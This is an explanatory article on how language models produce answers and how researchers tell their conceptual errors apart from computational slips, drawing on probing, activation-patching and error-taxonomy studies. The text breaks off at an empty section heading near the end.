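# Conceptual and computational errors in language models, and why models struggle to check their own work

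## How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them for mathematics, programming and other work that takes several steps. When a model gets such a problem wrong, it may have used a method that could never have worked (a conceptual error), or it may have used a good method but made a mistake in carrying it out (a computational error). Knowing how a model produces an answer helps in telling these errors apart and in judging whether the model can catch either one by itself.

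A small problem can illustrate most of how a language model produces an answer. A hall has 34 rows of 27 seats, and 59 seats are broken. How many seats can people use? The hall has 34 × 27 = 918 seats, and subtracting the 59 broken ones leaves 859.

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Before the network processes this question, a small program cuts the text into tokens, the units the model works on. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of digits, and each family of models cuts text differently. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for the word "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The differences matter more for numbers. Alibaba's Qwen models split every number into single digits (*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, 2026), so "918" becomes three tokens. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's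 open models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits, so they need only one token for "918".

The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two main parts of a layer, an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block brings information from the vectors of earlier tokens into each token's vector. In "34 × 27 =", for example, it can bring information about 34 and 27 into the vector for "=". The feed-forward block then processes each vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its values at a given layer and position are the model's activations there. After the last layer, the model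 converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model then picks the most probable token or draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities.

A forward pass is one run through all the network's layers, and it produces one token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is finished. Each pass uses only the trained weights and the text so far.

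This means that each token the model writes becomes input to everything after it. Suppose the model is working out 34 × 27 − 59 and writes "34 × 27 = 908". The later passes take in that 908 the same way as the user's 34 and 27, and the obvious continuation is 908 − 59 = 849, a correct subtraction from a wrong product. The model can still go on to write that the product should have been 918, but this adds text at the end without changing the earlier 908.

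It is also an awkward way to do arithmetic. If a Llama 3 model answers immediately, it has to produce all of "918" in a single pass. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with Google's Gemma 2, which produces one digit per pass. But Gemma 2 has to start with the 9, whereas people working on paper start with the ones digit, because the hundreds digit depends on what carries over from the right.

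Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested small open models on this. They gave five models 16,991 bare multiplications, including all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, with room for little more than the answer. Overall accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Most wrong answers were near misses. Those of Qwen3.5-2B were off by 1.1% on average, about the difference between 908 and the correct 918. When that model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, so 938 would have been a more typical error than 908. The other model families they tested showed no such pattern.

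### Writing the steps down

A model can get around the limits of a single pass by spreading the work over many passes. It does this by writing a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps before the final answer. For the hall, the chain might contain 7 × 34 = 238, then 20 × 34 = 680, then 238 + 680 = 918. Each of these steps is far easier than computing the whole product in one pass.

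In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write out reasoning steps before answering by putting eight worked examples in front of the question. This more than doubled the performance of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models of the time on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. Two control experiments help explain why. In one, before answering, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed. This gave it extra passes but no useful content, and it did about as well as with no steps. In the other, the model gave its answer before its reasoning, and there was again no real gain. The benefit seems to come from having the content of the steps written before the answer, where later passes can use it.

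Written steps can also contain errors. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3-8B multiplying 62 by 79. The model wrote both partial products correctly, 558 and 4340, but gave their sum as 4858 instead of 4898.

Wei's models needed the worked examples in the prompt, but current models write out their steps without being shown how because they learned to do so in training. In pre-training, developers train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. All later training is called post-training. In some of it, the model learns to imitate good answers. Some of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rewards the good attempts, and the training adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely.

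*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows how large the effect can be. Its models learned multiplication from examples of which only a fraction, such as one in ten or one in four, included the full working. The rest gave only the answer. After pre-training, a model that always took the most probable token got almost nothing right, but after reinforcement learning it got everything right. When the pre-trained model drew its tokens at random instead, its accuracy in some runs rose to roughly the share of examples that included the working. This suggests that the model could already multiply when it wrote out the steps, and that reinforcement learning mainly got it to write them out every time.

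Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) distinguishes these from "conventional" models, which lack that training. The gap between the two is wide on hard arithmetic. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (2025), Kreitner, Hager and colleagues tested eight of the leading models at the time on calculations with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. Nearly all could add, but in multiplication, the models that wrote little or no reasoning got at most 60% on a score that roughly counts how many leading digits are right. The models that did well on the harder operations used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per calculation.

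### Tool calls

A model can also leave the multiplication to something else. In a tool call, the model writes a request, an ordinary program runs it, and the result goes into the text that the model continues from. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, breaks this into five steps. For the hall they would go like this:

1. The developer's software sends the model the question, along with a description of a tool, say a Python interpreter.
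2. The model produces tokens that form a request, such as "34 * 27 - 59", and stops.
3. The software takes the expression out of the request and runs it, which gives 859.
4. The software sends the result back, together with the original question and the model's own request.
5. The model produces its reply, with the 859 now sitting in its input.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model only writes the text of the request, and it learns to write requests in the right format largely through training. If the request contains 34 + 27 where it should contain 34 × 27, the interpreter will add the numbers instead of multiplying them.

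The program may run on the developer's computer or on the AI company's servers. When it runs on the company's servers, the response usually arrives with the result already in it, so someone who sees only the sentence "859 seats are usable" can't tell whether forward passes or an interpreter did the multiplication. This complicates research. Kreitner and colleagues told the commercial models in their study not to use calculators, and the visible reasoning looked as if the models had complied, but the researchers couldn't be certain, so they treat those models' scores as an upper bound.

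### Looking inside a model

Anyone with a model's weights can record its activations and study them, most simply with a linear probe. Researchers run the model on many problems whose answers they know, save the activations at one layer and one position, and fit a weighted sum that predicts some quantity from them, such as a digit of the answer. If the prediction also works on new problems, the activations carry that quantity in an easily readable form. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared probes to thermometers because they measure the model without changing it. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that a probe on GPT-2's vectors for the numbers up to 999 can predict the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly, but does no better than chance for 3, 7 or 9. In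 *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) found that simple probes on Gemma 2 2B could predict the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy, on a set of problems where the model's own first digit was wrong about half the time. A probe might be adding the two numbers in the question itself, so this result does not establish that the model had computed the correct sum. Sun and colleagues argue that the probe was not doing the addition, because the two numbers were readable in an early layer and the sum only much later, but they claim only that the activations hold partial, noisy information about the correct result. A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

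Activation patching tests whether a model uses particular activations to produce its output. Researchers run the model on one prompt and save its activations, then run it on a similar prompt for comparison. They then repeat the second prompt, replacing some of its activations with the saved ones, and see how the output changes. In an example from Baeumel and colleagues, the model normally answers 578 to 347 + 231 and 773 to 261 + 512. When they copied the activations of only the neurons that seemed to handle the units digit from the second prompt into the first, the answer to the first became 573, which keeps its own hundreds and tens digits but has the units digit of the other sum. In Llama 3 8B, patches of this kind for the units digit of an addition produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of the test pairs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024)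 discusses the method's pitfalls at length. A patch only reveals the components that process the difference between the two chosen prompts. Some components also become active only when others fail, so a component can look less important than it is.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used both methods to find out when a model does the arithmetic in problems like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing its steps, the best probe found the value of A only 17.9% of the time. Once the model was writing, that rose to 100%, and eight other open models showed much the same pattern. In the patching tests, copying activations into the written steps changed the final answer, while copying them into the question had little effect. Both results indicate that the model worked out the answer to these problems while it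 wrote the steps. These were toy problems with single-digit values, though, and they don't show that every written step matters. On GSM8K problems, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that steps beyond about 85% of the way through had little influence on the answer.

### Two wrong answers

Two models could get the hall problem wrong in different ways. The first miscalculates 34 × 27 as 908, subtracts 59 and answers 849. The second does its arithmetic correctly but adds 34 and 27 instead of multiplying them, gets 61, subtracts 59 and answers that the hall has 2 usable seats.

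Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from LaMDA 137B, an older Google model, and judged that 46% had nearly correct reasoning apart from a minor mistake, such as a miscalculation or a missing step. The other 54% had major errors in understanding or coherence.

Each model's mistake is now part of the input to whatever it writes next. If the first model redid its multiplication, it might well get 918, but the second would get 61 again if it redid its addition. What would each model need to detect that something is wrong?

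## What makes an error conceptual or computational

Suppose both models from the hall problem had used a perfect calculator for every sum and product they chose to do. The model that wrote 908 would have reached the correct answer, 859, but the model that added 34 and 27 would still have answered 2.

A conceptual error is a wrong choice of method, or a misunderstanding of the problem or of a principle, that would make the answer wrong even if the solver carried out every later step perfectly. A computational error is a slip in execution, which means carrying out the steps of a chosen method. Examples are a wrong sum, a copying mistake or a lost minus sign in an otherwise suitable method. One answer can contain both kinds of error. For example, if a problem calls for a different operation and a model adds 34 and 27 to get 51, it has chosen the wrong operation and also added incorrectly.

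### Older versions of the distinction

*Methodological Preliminaries* (Chomsky, 1965) drew a similar line for people, separating speakers' knowledge of their language (competence) from their actual use of it (performance). Someone who loses track of a long sentence and ends it ungrammatically still knows the grammar. Chomsky listed limited memory, distraction and errors that may be "random or characteristic" among the things that affect only performance. A person can therefore make the same performance error habitually, so an error's regularity doesn't prove that the knowledge behind it is faulty. This is also true of models. The odd-or-even pattern in Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits is a very regular way of miscalculating.

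Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action that the person didn't intend. He examined about 1,000 incidents, roughly 200 of them from his own collection. In one example, he means to drive to the fish store, which is along almost the same route as his home, and ends up at home without any fish. He explicitly excluded errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems. He also noticed that people catch many slips as they make them, and concluded that the mechanism that monitors behavior must be separate from the one that selects and carries out the action. It is much less clear whether a language model has a comparable monitoring mechanism.

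The errors Norman left out are close to what Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, calls mistakes, where the actions go as planned but the plan is inadequate. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney problems has made a mistake. So has a junior doctor who doesn't know that kidney disease calls for an adjustment. Better arithmetic would not prevent either mistake. *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* applies Reason's scheme to learners and counts misconceptions as a source of mistakes.

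Norman's and Reason's definitions both depend on what the person intended. A physician can say "I meant 0.5", but a model's account of what it intended is more output, which may be wrong. The definitions of conceptual and computational errors therefore refer to the method, which a reader can often find in the written steps. When a model writes only an answer, there may be no method to find. An answer of 2 seats strongly suggests that the model added, but an answer of 849 could have come from several different slips.

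Research on children's arithmetic complicates the distinction between conceptual and computational errors, because a child can make the same apparent slip every time. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a pupil who answered 1345 to 328 + 917. He added 8 and 7, wrote 5 and carried 1. He then added 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4. In the last column, he added 3, 9 and the same carried 1 again, because he had never cleared it. A child who keeps track of carries on his fingers could do this by forgetting to bend them back.

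Another of their pupils wrote down the carry and dropped the units digit whenever a column came to ten or more. His answer to 2975 + 1828 was 3191 instead of 4803. He was following his rule carefully, but for much of the school year his teacher thought his arithmetic was random. Because this sum came from a word problem, the teacher also assumed he had trouble with word problems. Brown and colleagues found that pupils are typically good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones. The researchers call such a fault in a procedure a bug.

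Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, say that a pupil has a bug only if one faulty procedure generates all the answers on a test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. They argue that bugs arise when a pupil gets stuck because he never learned part of a procedure or forgot it, for example when he has to take 1 away from 0, and invents a patch so that he can keep going.

### Hard cases

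A carrying rule misapplied the same way every time is a bug, and researchers have classified such bugs differently. VanLehn's *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* describes bugs as "small, local misconceptions", while *A Framework for Cognitive Diagnosis* separates bugs from misconceptions and proposes that errors due to misconceptions violate principles of the subject.

I̶t depends on the task.

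If the task is to add 328 and 917, column addition is the method. The pupil has that method wrong, and following the pupil's version perfectly gives 1345 every time, so the error is conceptual. In the hall problem, the method is to multiply and then subtract, and adding 238 and 680 is part of executing it. The same faulty carrying would be a computational error there, and a calculator would remove it. Anyone who labels errors has to decide beforehand where the method ends and execution begins.

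A sign error can be conceptual or computational. Someone who writes 5 − (−3) = 2 may have lost a minus sign while copying, or may believe that subtracting a negative number makes the total smaller, and we can't tell which from that line alone. *MathAgent* (2025) classifies sign mistakes as calculation errors, along with unit conversion mistakes. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of engineering problems, has a separate category for errors in signs and directions. That makes sense in engineering, where a wrong sign can mean that the solver has misunderstood which way a force points.

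A model can reach the right answer by a wrong method. Suppose it counts the seats in a hall by adding the number of rows to the number of seats per row, when it should multiply them. In a hall with two rows of two seats, it gets the correct answer, 4, by luck, but the same method would fail in almost any other hall. For the definition to cover this case, "spoil the answer" has to refer to answers to problems of this kind in general.

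When a model reaches the right answer despite an error in its written reasoning, the error usually lies outside the main argument or doesn't affect the conclusion. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 pieces of written reasoning that contained an error but ended in the right answer. In eight, the error was in a line of thought the model was only exploring, or the model repaired it before concluding. Seven errors concerned side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic errors that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two of the 24 had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer. One of those two answered a question about a violin with a mute on its bridge. Part of the question was whether a quantity goes up or down, so a guess had a fair chance of being right.

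A wrong principle is also hard to detect automatically when the answer is right. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers, and their numerical checks caught none of them. They then asked four language models to judge the altered steps. GPT-5 caught 20 of the 60, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 8, Grok 4.6 caught 22, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro caught 16 of the 51 for which it returned a verdict. On 60 planted arithmetic errors, the models each caught between 43 and 52. Anyone can find a wrong sum by recomputing it, but recomputing could not expose the misstated rules because the numbers next to them were all correct.

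A model can state a formula correctly and still make a conceptual error in using it. For example, it might write that a² + b² = c² in a right-angled triangle, then apply this to a triangle without a right angle. The error is conceptual because careful arithmetic would not correct the answer. If the triangle does have a right angle but the model copies a side of 6 as 8, the error is computational. Putting the longest side in place of *a* could be either, depending on whether the model mixed up two numbers or misunderstood what the letters stand for.

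Some taxonomies separate knowing a formula from using it. *K12Vista* (2025) has one category for lacking the relevant knowledge and another for applying it wrongly. *MathEDU* (2025), which classifies students' errors, separates students who misapply a concept from those who can't begin because they lack it. Both would count as conceptual errors here. *MathEDU* also divides computational errors into calculation errors and careless ones, such as substituting the wrong number.

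*Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) includes a problem that asks for the smallest number of eggs a friend could have, given that she has at least 200 and that packing them in twelves or in thirteens leaves one over. A model answered 157, which is 12 × 13 + 1 and meets every condition except the minimum of 200. The correct answer is 313. In a person, this might well be a lapse of memory, but by the definition it is a conceptual error, because the model ignored a condition and correctly solved a different problem.

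### Three tests

The most direct test is to keep the method in a written solution, redo every calculation correctly, and see whether the answer is right. Researchers can run this test as an experiment by having a program do the calculations.

Another test is to have the model answer again and see whether the error recurs. A wrong method should produce the same error repeatedly, while a slip should appear only in some attempts. But a model that always takes the most probable token will tend to repeat its slips too, so researchers need to sample tokens at random or change the numbers in the problem. Recurrence is also imperfect evidence. A model may choose a wrong method in only some of its attempts, and the summary *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)* notes that even children's bugs are not totally consistent. Conversely, Chomsky's characteristic errors recur even though the underlying knowledge is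 sound.

We can also look for a rule that predicts the wrong answers. Anyone who knows the rule of the pupil who dropped his units digits can work out that he will answer 3191. The odd-or-even pattern in Qwen3.5-2B is a much weaker predictor because it only narrows a wrong digit down to four candidates.

When these tests disagree, the perfect execution test should take priority. If a model always answers 908 to 34 × 27, the error recurs and is completely predictable, but a calculator would fix it in the hall problem, so it is computational. Recurrence and rule-following still help identify where an error came from, especially when the written steps are unclear.

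### Labelling errors step by step

In *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, Zhang and Graf (2025) applied a version of the distinction to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Of these, o1 and R1 are reasoning models. All four are old by the standards of late 2026.

They gave the models three types of problem: multiplying two five-digit numbers, finding two two-digit numbers from their sum and product, and solving Diophantine equations, which call for whole-number solutions. One such equation is 2x³ = 3y², which has the solution x = 6 and y = 12. The solutions had to be positive. Each model attempted ten problems of each type three times, and the table gives the number of correct answers out of 30 for each type.

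| Problem type | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two five-digit numbers | 2 | 28 | 30 | 4 |
| Two numbers from their sum and product | 25 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Diophantine equation | 8 | 21 | 25 | 20 |

R1 scored 4 out of 30 in multiplication, which is surprising for a reasoning model. Zhang and Graf attribute the low score to "overthinking" and note that the score is inconsistent with the model's results on earlier benchmarks.

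They then split the solutions into steps and gave each step one of four labels. A procedural error is a mistake in copying, arithmetic or handling symbols, without any underlying misunderstanding. A conceptual error is misunderstanding or misapplying a concept, misunderstanding the problem, or reasoning badly from one step to the next. An impasse is a step where the solver can't go on. Every other step is "conditionally correct", meaning correct ignoring errors in earlier steps. In the hall problem, 908 − 59 = 849 would be conditionally correct, and only the earlier line that introduced the 908 would count as an error.

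Procedural errors were the most frequent. GPT-4o made more of them than any other model, in multiplication and on the Diophantine equations. The conceptual errors that Zhang and Graf single out came from GPT-4o, V3 and R1, all on the Diophantine equations. The choice of problems partly explains this. Multiplying two five-digit numbers follows a familiar method, which leaves little room for a conceptual error, while a Diophantine equation requires the solver to find an approach.

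How reliable are these labels? The o1 model assigned them, and human experts verified a portion. As a check, one expert went through 70 steps from the multiplication problems, which both GPT-4o and o1 had labelled. Zhang and Graf measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of steps on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If nearly every step is correct, two labellers who mark almost every step "correct" will often agree even if they don't notice the same errors. With 90% agreement and 80% expected by chance, for instance, kappa is only 0.5. GPT-4o's labels had a kappa of 0.366 with the expert's, and o1's had 0.737.

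Even 0.737 is probably too high, because the expert checked the models' labels instead of labelling the steps independently, and people tend to go along with a label they are shown. All the steps also came from multiplication, so they hardly test whether o1 can tell a conceptual error from a procedural one.

The labelling found no faulty step in some wrong answers from V3 in multiplication, GPT-4o on the sum-and-product problems and o1 on the Diophantine equations. Zhang and Graf suggest that models predict tokens instead of calculating explicitly, which makes them prone to subtle numerical inaccuracies. That might explain a wrong number, but not why it appears in none of the steps. If every step is correct given the steps before it, and the final answer is one of the steps, then the final answer must be correct. So either the labelling missed an error or the error occurred between the last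 labelled step and the answer. o1 labelled its own Diophantine solutions and found no errors, although five of its 30 answers were wrong.

Zhang and Graf also had pairs of agents discuss the problems in a chat. GPT-4o went from 2 to 14 correct answers in multiplication, from 25 to 30 on the sum-and-product problems and from 8 to 15 on the Diophantine equations. V3 went from 21 to 30 on the Diophantine equations. These are large gains, but two agents also produce more text and make more attempts than one model. It's hard to say how much the discussion itself contributed without a comparison that gives a single model the same extra attempts.

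### Reading 137 wrong answers

Gull and colleagues used human labellers and tested much newer models. Their benchmark has 150 templates, small programs that generate an engineering problem and its full solution. They sampled 137 wrong answers from four models: 19 from Claude Sonnet 5, 39 each from GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B, and 40 from gpt-oss-20b. Three experts in the relevant branch of engineering read each answer.

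The three experts worked down a list of categories from the most fundamental to the least, and chose the first that applied. By majority vote, 87 of the 137 were calculation errors, 39 were conceptual errors, and four were sign errors. A conceptual error here means a hallucination, a wrong setup or assumption, or a wrong formula or principle. The experts found no error in the remaining seven, so the automatic check had probably marked correct answers wrong.

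The order of the list makes the 87 more convincing. An answer with both a wrong formula and a wrong sum counts as a formula error, so if anything the procedure favors conceptual errors. The experts also agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.912 (Fleiss's version, which handles more than two labellers). This shows that they applied the categories consistently, but not that the categories are the right ones.

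The overall figure obscures differences between models and between levels of difficulty. gpt-oss-20b made 18 conceptual errors and 18 calculation errors, while GPT-5.4 mini made 7 conceptual errors and 29 calculation errors. Excluding verdicts of "no error", calculation errors made up 92% of the experts' verdicts on easy problems but about 60% on intermediate and advanced ones, and conceptual errors rose from 8% to about 35%.

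The models gave the wrong answers in their default settings, under which GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B didn't reason at length before answering. When Gull and colleagues turned reasoning on, GPT-5.4 mini's score on the whole benchmark rose from 0.852 to 0.969 and Gemma's from 0.872 to 0.942. These models might therefore avoid many of the calculation errors in the sample by writing more steps.

Models also slip in answers that turn out to be correct, so counting only wrong answers understates how often they slip. A program recomputed the calculations shown in correct answers from eleven models, which ran with reasoning on if they offered it. It flagged at least one calculation in 0.6% of the correct answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and in 23.2% of those from Qwen3-235B-2507. An expert reviewed 189 of the flags and confirmed 171 as real slips. Part of the gap arises because Qwen's responses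 contained about three times as many calculations that the program could check.

### How the categories decide the result

Zhang and Graf count a misread problem as a conceptual error, but other taxonomies don't. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) reserves the term for an inappropriate theorem, formula, definition or strategy, and has separate categories for faulty reasoning, wrong equations and misread questions. Adding 34 and 27 in the hall problem could plausibly fit three of these categories. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) has no main category for conceptual errors. It lists conceptual misunderstanding under "false premise", next to misinterpreted units, and puts misapplied operations under "false rule". *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) adapts a scheme from programming education and has five classes of error. Only one is for slips, and the other four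 are for missing knowledge, misconceptions, wrong choices of procedure and failures to see how the parts of a problem interact.

Yoshida and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a conventional model from 2024, the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a collection that runs from secondary school to early university level. They read 583 wrong answers and sorted the errors by hand into 21 classes under five headings. Nearly half of the 583 problems came from the hardest of the collection's five difficulty levels.

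They counted 185 errors in understanding the problem, 32 in knowledge of mathematical concepts, 135 in arithmetic and algebra, and 230 in logic and reasoning. They put another 52 cases under "others". In 37 of these, the model reached the right conclusion and then gave a different final answer, and the other 15 weren't really errors. Without those 15, the counts add up to 619, which is more than 583 because some answers fall into several classes.

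What share of these errors is conceptual? It depends on which headings one includes.

| What counts as conceptual | Conceptual | All other errors | Conceptual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept knowledge only | 32 | 587 | 5% |
| Concept knowledge and problem understanding | 217 | 402 | 35% |
| Both of these, plus logic and reasoning | 447 | 172 | 72% |

In the same set of answers, Llama rarely makes conceptual errors under the narrowest grouping, but nearly all of its errors are conceptual under the widest.

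The perfect-execution test rules out the narrowest grouping. A model that misreads the problem will get it wrong however well it calculates. The same is true of three classes under logic and reasoning: applying an inappropriate theorem (77 cases), choosing an inappropriate strategy (18) and mishandling the problem's conditions so that the method is unsuitable (12). Adding these three classes to the 217 gives 324, or 52%. The other errors under that heading are harder to classify. They include 57 invalid inferences, which look conceptual, but also 38 cases where the model picked the wrong answer from candidates it had already derived and 14 where it put the wrong values into a suitable formula, many of which could be slips. A reasonable estimate is that somewhat more than half of this model's errors on these problems were conceptual.

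Gull and colleagues found the reverse, but the two results are compatible. Gull's problems come from templates with a standard derivation, and many mainly require the right formula and careful arithmetic, while the MATH problems more often require the solver to find an approach. Also, 69 of Llama's errors in understanding came from misreading figures, tables and charts, which are hard for a text-only model to interpret. Either ratio might differ for another model or set of problems.

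Yoshida and colleagues also used their classes to write a prompt. Its five questions, such as whether the model had taken in all the conditions in the text, targeted eight of the frequent classes. On 4,300 MATH problems, the prompt reduced Llama's average number of wrong answers from 1,111 to 1,079, while a general request to pay attention reduced it to 1,105. For Qwen3-32B, the number fell from 692 to 443, although a simpler prompt with two broad questions reduced it to 474. Yoshida and colleagues didn't classify the remaining errors, so it isn't known whether the drop came from the targeted classes. In the egg problem, the five questions did lead the model to account for the minimum of 200 and correctly answer 313, so it had been capable of solving the problem all along.

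## Knowing a method and carrying it out

A model can set up the hall problem correctly as 34 × 27 − 59 and still answer 849. Final answers alone don't show how many of a model's failures are of this kind. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested separately whether models could set up a problem and whether they could do the calculation. It covered seven conventional models: Llama-3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (trained weights) and Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. The problems came from GSM8K, where a solution takes two to eight steps, and from SVAMP, whose one-step problems often include irrelevant numbers.

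Each problem had four forms. In the example below, Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes. The last column gives the average rise in GSM8K accuracy for the four largest models when they wrote a chain of thought first.

| Form | Question | Correct answer | Gain from chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | What does Weng earn in 50 minutes at 12 dollars an hour? | 10 | 62.8 points |
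| Calculation | What is 12 × (50/60)? | 10 | 58.7 points |
| Formulation with numbers | Same as the original, but the answer must be an expression | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 points |
| Formulation with symbols | What does Weng earn in y minutes at x dollars an hour? | x × (y/60) | 6.7 points |

Cheng and colleagues found that, without a chain of thought, models wrote the right expression for a GSM8K problem more often than they computed its value correctly. A chain of thought greatly improved their calculation but helped much less with writing the expression, where the two largest Qwen models gained only about one point. The paper concludes that a poor score without a chain of thought often reflects bad arithmetic rather than bad reasoning.

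The comparison is slightly uneven, because a model that answers "10" has to do all its work in one or two forward passes, while one that answers "12 × (50/60)" gets a new pass for every token. This makes writing an expression a little like writing out steps.

The symbolic form also seems to understate what a model can do. Llama-3 8B wrote the right symbolic expression for 45.7% of the problems, or 56.7% with a chain of thought. But the chain of thought raised its score on the original problems by 64.8 points, so it must have solved at least 64.8% of those, including some that it couldn't put into a single formula. Cheng and colleagues raise the possibility that it saw some of the originals in training. Alternatively, it may find a long problem easier to formulate one step at a time.

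On SVAMP, by contrast, even the 1B and 3B Llama models calculated well, often better than they formulated the problems. Choosing subtraction and ignoring an irrelevant number is harder than working out 5 − 3. In these tests, calculation limited the models' performance when they had to do several operations in one go.

### From operation to answer in one pass

Cheng and colleagues also looked for the point in a single forward pass where Llama-3 8B selects an operation. They used pairs of short problems with numbers up to 50, identical except for the event described. For example, someone with some seashells either finds more or loses a few to the tide.

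In Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, attention brings the operation, such as plus or minus, into the last token's vector around layers 13 and 14. It brings in the two numbers at layers 15 and 16, and the feed-forward blocks produce the answer from about layer 18. Cheng and colleagues call this order "abstract-then-compute" and also found it in Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, at later layers.

Activation patching supports this. The researchers gave Llama a symbolic problem whose answer was x − y and saved the activations for the last token. They then gave it a problem that called for 5 + 3 and replaced one layer's activations with the saved ones. From layer 13 on, this made 2 more likely and 8 less likely, and around layer 15 the model's preferred answer switched from 8 to 2. The symbolic problem contained no numbers, so the patch could only have carried over the subtraction. The patch worked about as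 well when the two problems had unrelated stories.

In another test, they patched from a problem that required 5 + 3 into one that required 11 − 7. At layer 14 the patch favored 18, which is 11 + 7, because it carried over the addition but not yet the numbers. At later layers it favored 8, the answer to 5 + 3.

So the model can represent the right operation several layers before it calculates, which makes a purely computational error possible. This evidence comes mostly from one-step problems, though. Llama-3 8B got only 16.5% of two-operation problems right, so Cheng and colleagues used only the Qwen models for their tests on those problems.

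### Many partial rules instead of one algorithm

A person who adds 34 and 27 on paper follows one procedure that works for any two numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes language models as using a much less orderly "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to simple patterns and make some answers more likely. One neuron in layer 30, for example, raises the probability of results between 4 and 6.

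No such rule can give an answer alone, but several together can. For 34 + 27, one rule might favor results between 55 and 65, and another might favor results that end in 1. Only 61 fits both. If the rule about the last digit misfires, the answer might be off by only one, at 62. This would fit the near misses that Bolton and colleagues found in multiplication, although they didn't trace those to particular neurons. Anthropic's researchers found something similar in Claude, where one pathway estimates the size of a sum and another gets its last digit.

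Even though the model has no general procedure for addition, an error of this kind in the hall problem would still be computational, because a calculator would fix it.

Long multiplication is harder to do this way. When we multiply two four-digit numbers, the thousands column alone is the sum of four products of digits plus a carry, and the carry depends on every column to the right. A model that answers immediately has to compute these products, store them and retrieve them when it writes the digit that depends on them.

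*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares standard training with implicit chain of thought, a method in which the training examples start with written steps and gradually lose them. According to an article from the University of Chicago, where some of the researchers work, small models with 2 to 12 layers got under 1% of four-digit multiplication problems right after standard training. A model trained by implicit chain of thought got 100% right without writing any steps. The researchers could read running sums from its activations, but not from those of a model with standard training.

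They then added an objective to the training of a two-layer model that had failed completely. The model also had to predict the running sum at each step, and its accuracy rose to 99%. So even a two-layer network can multiply four-digit numbers, but this one had lacked a training signal that led it to keep the intermediate results. The article's claim that four-digit multiplication defeats even state-of-the-art systems holds at most for answers without written steps. The reasoning model o1 got all 30 of Zhang and Graf's five-digit products right.

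*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) objects that the long-range dependencies come from writing the digits in a line. If the products of digits are laid out on a grid, each step needs only its neighbors, and a model with 321 parameters can do the multiplication. But language models read and write numbers in a line, so they still face the difficulty.

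### Answering with no written steps

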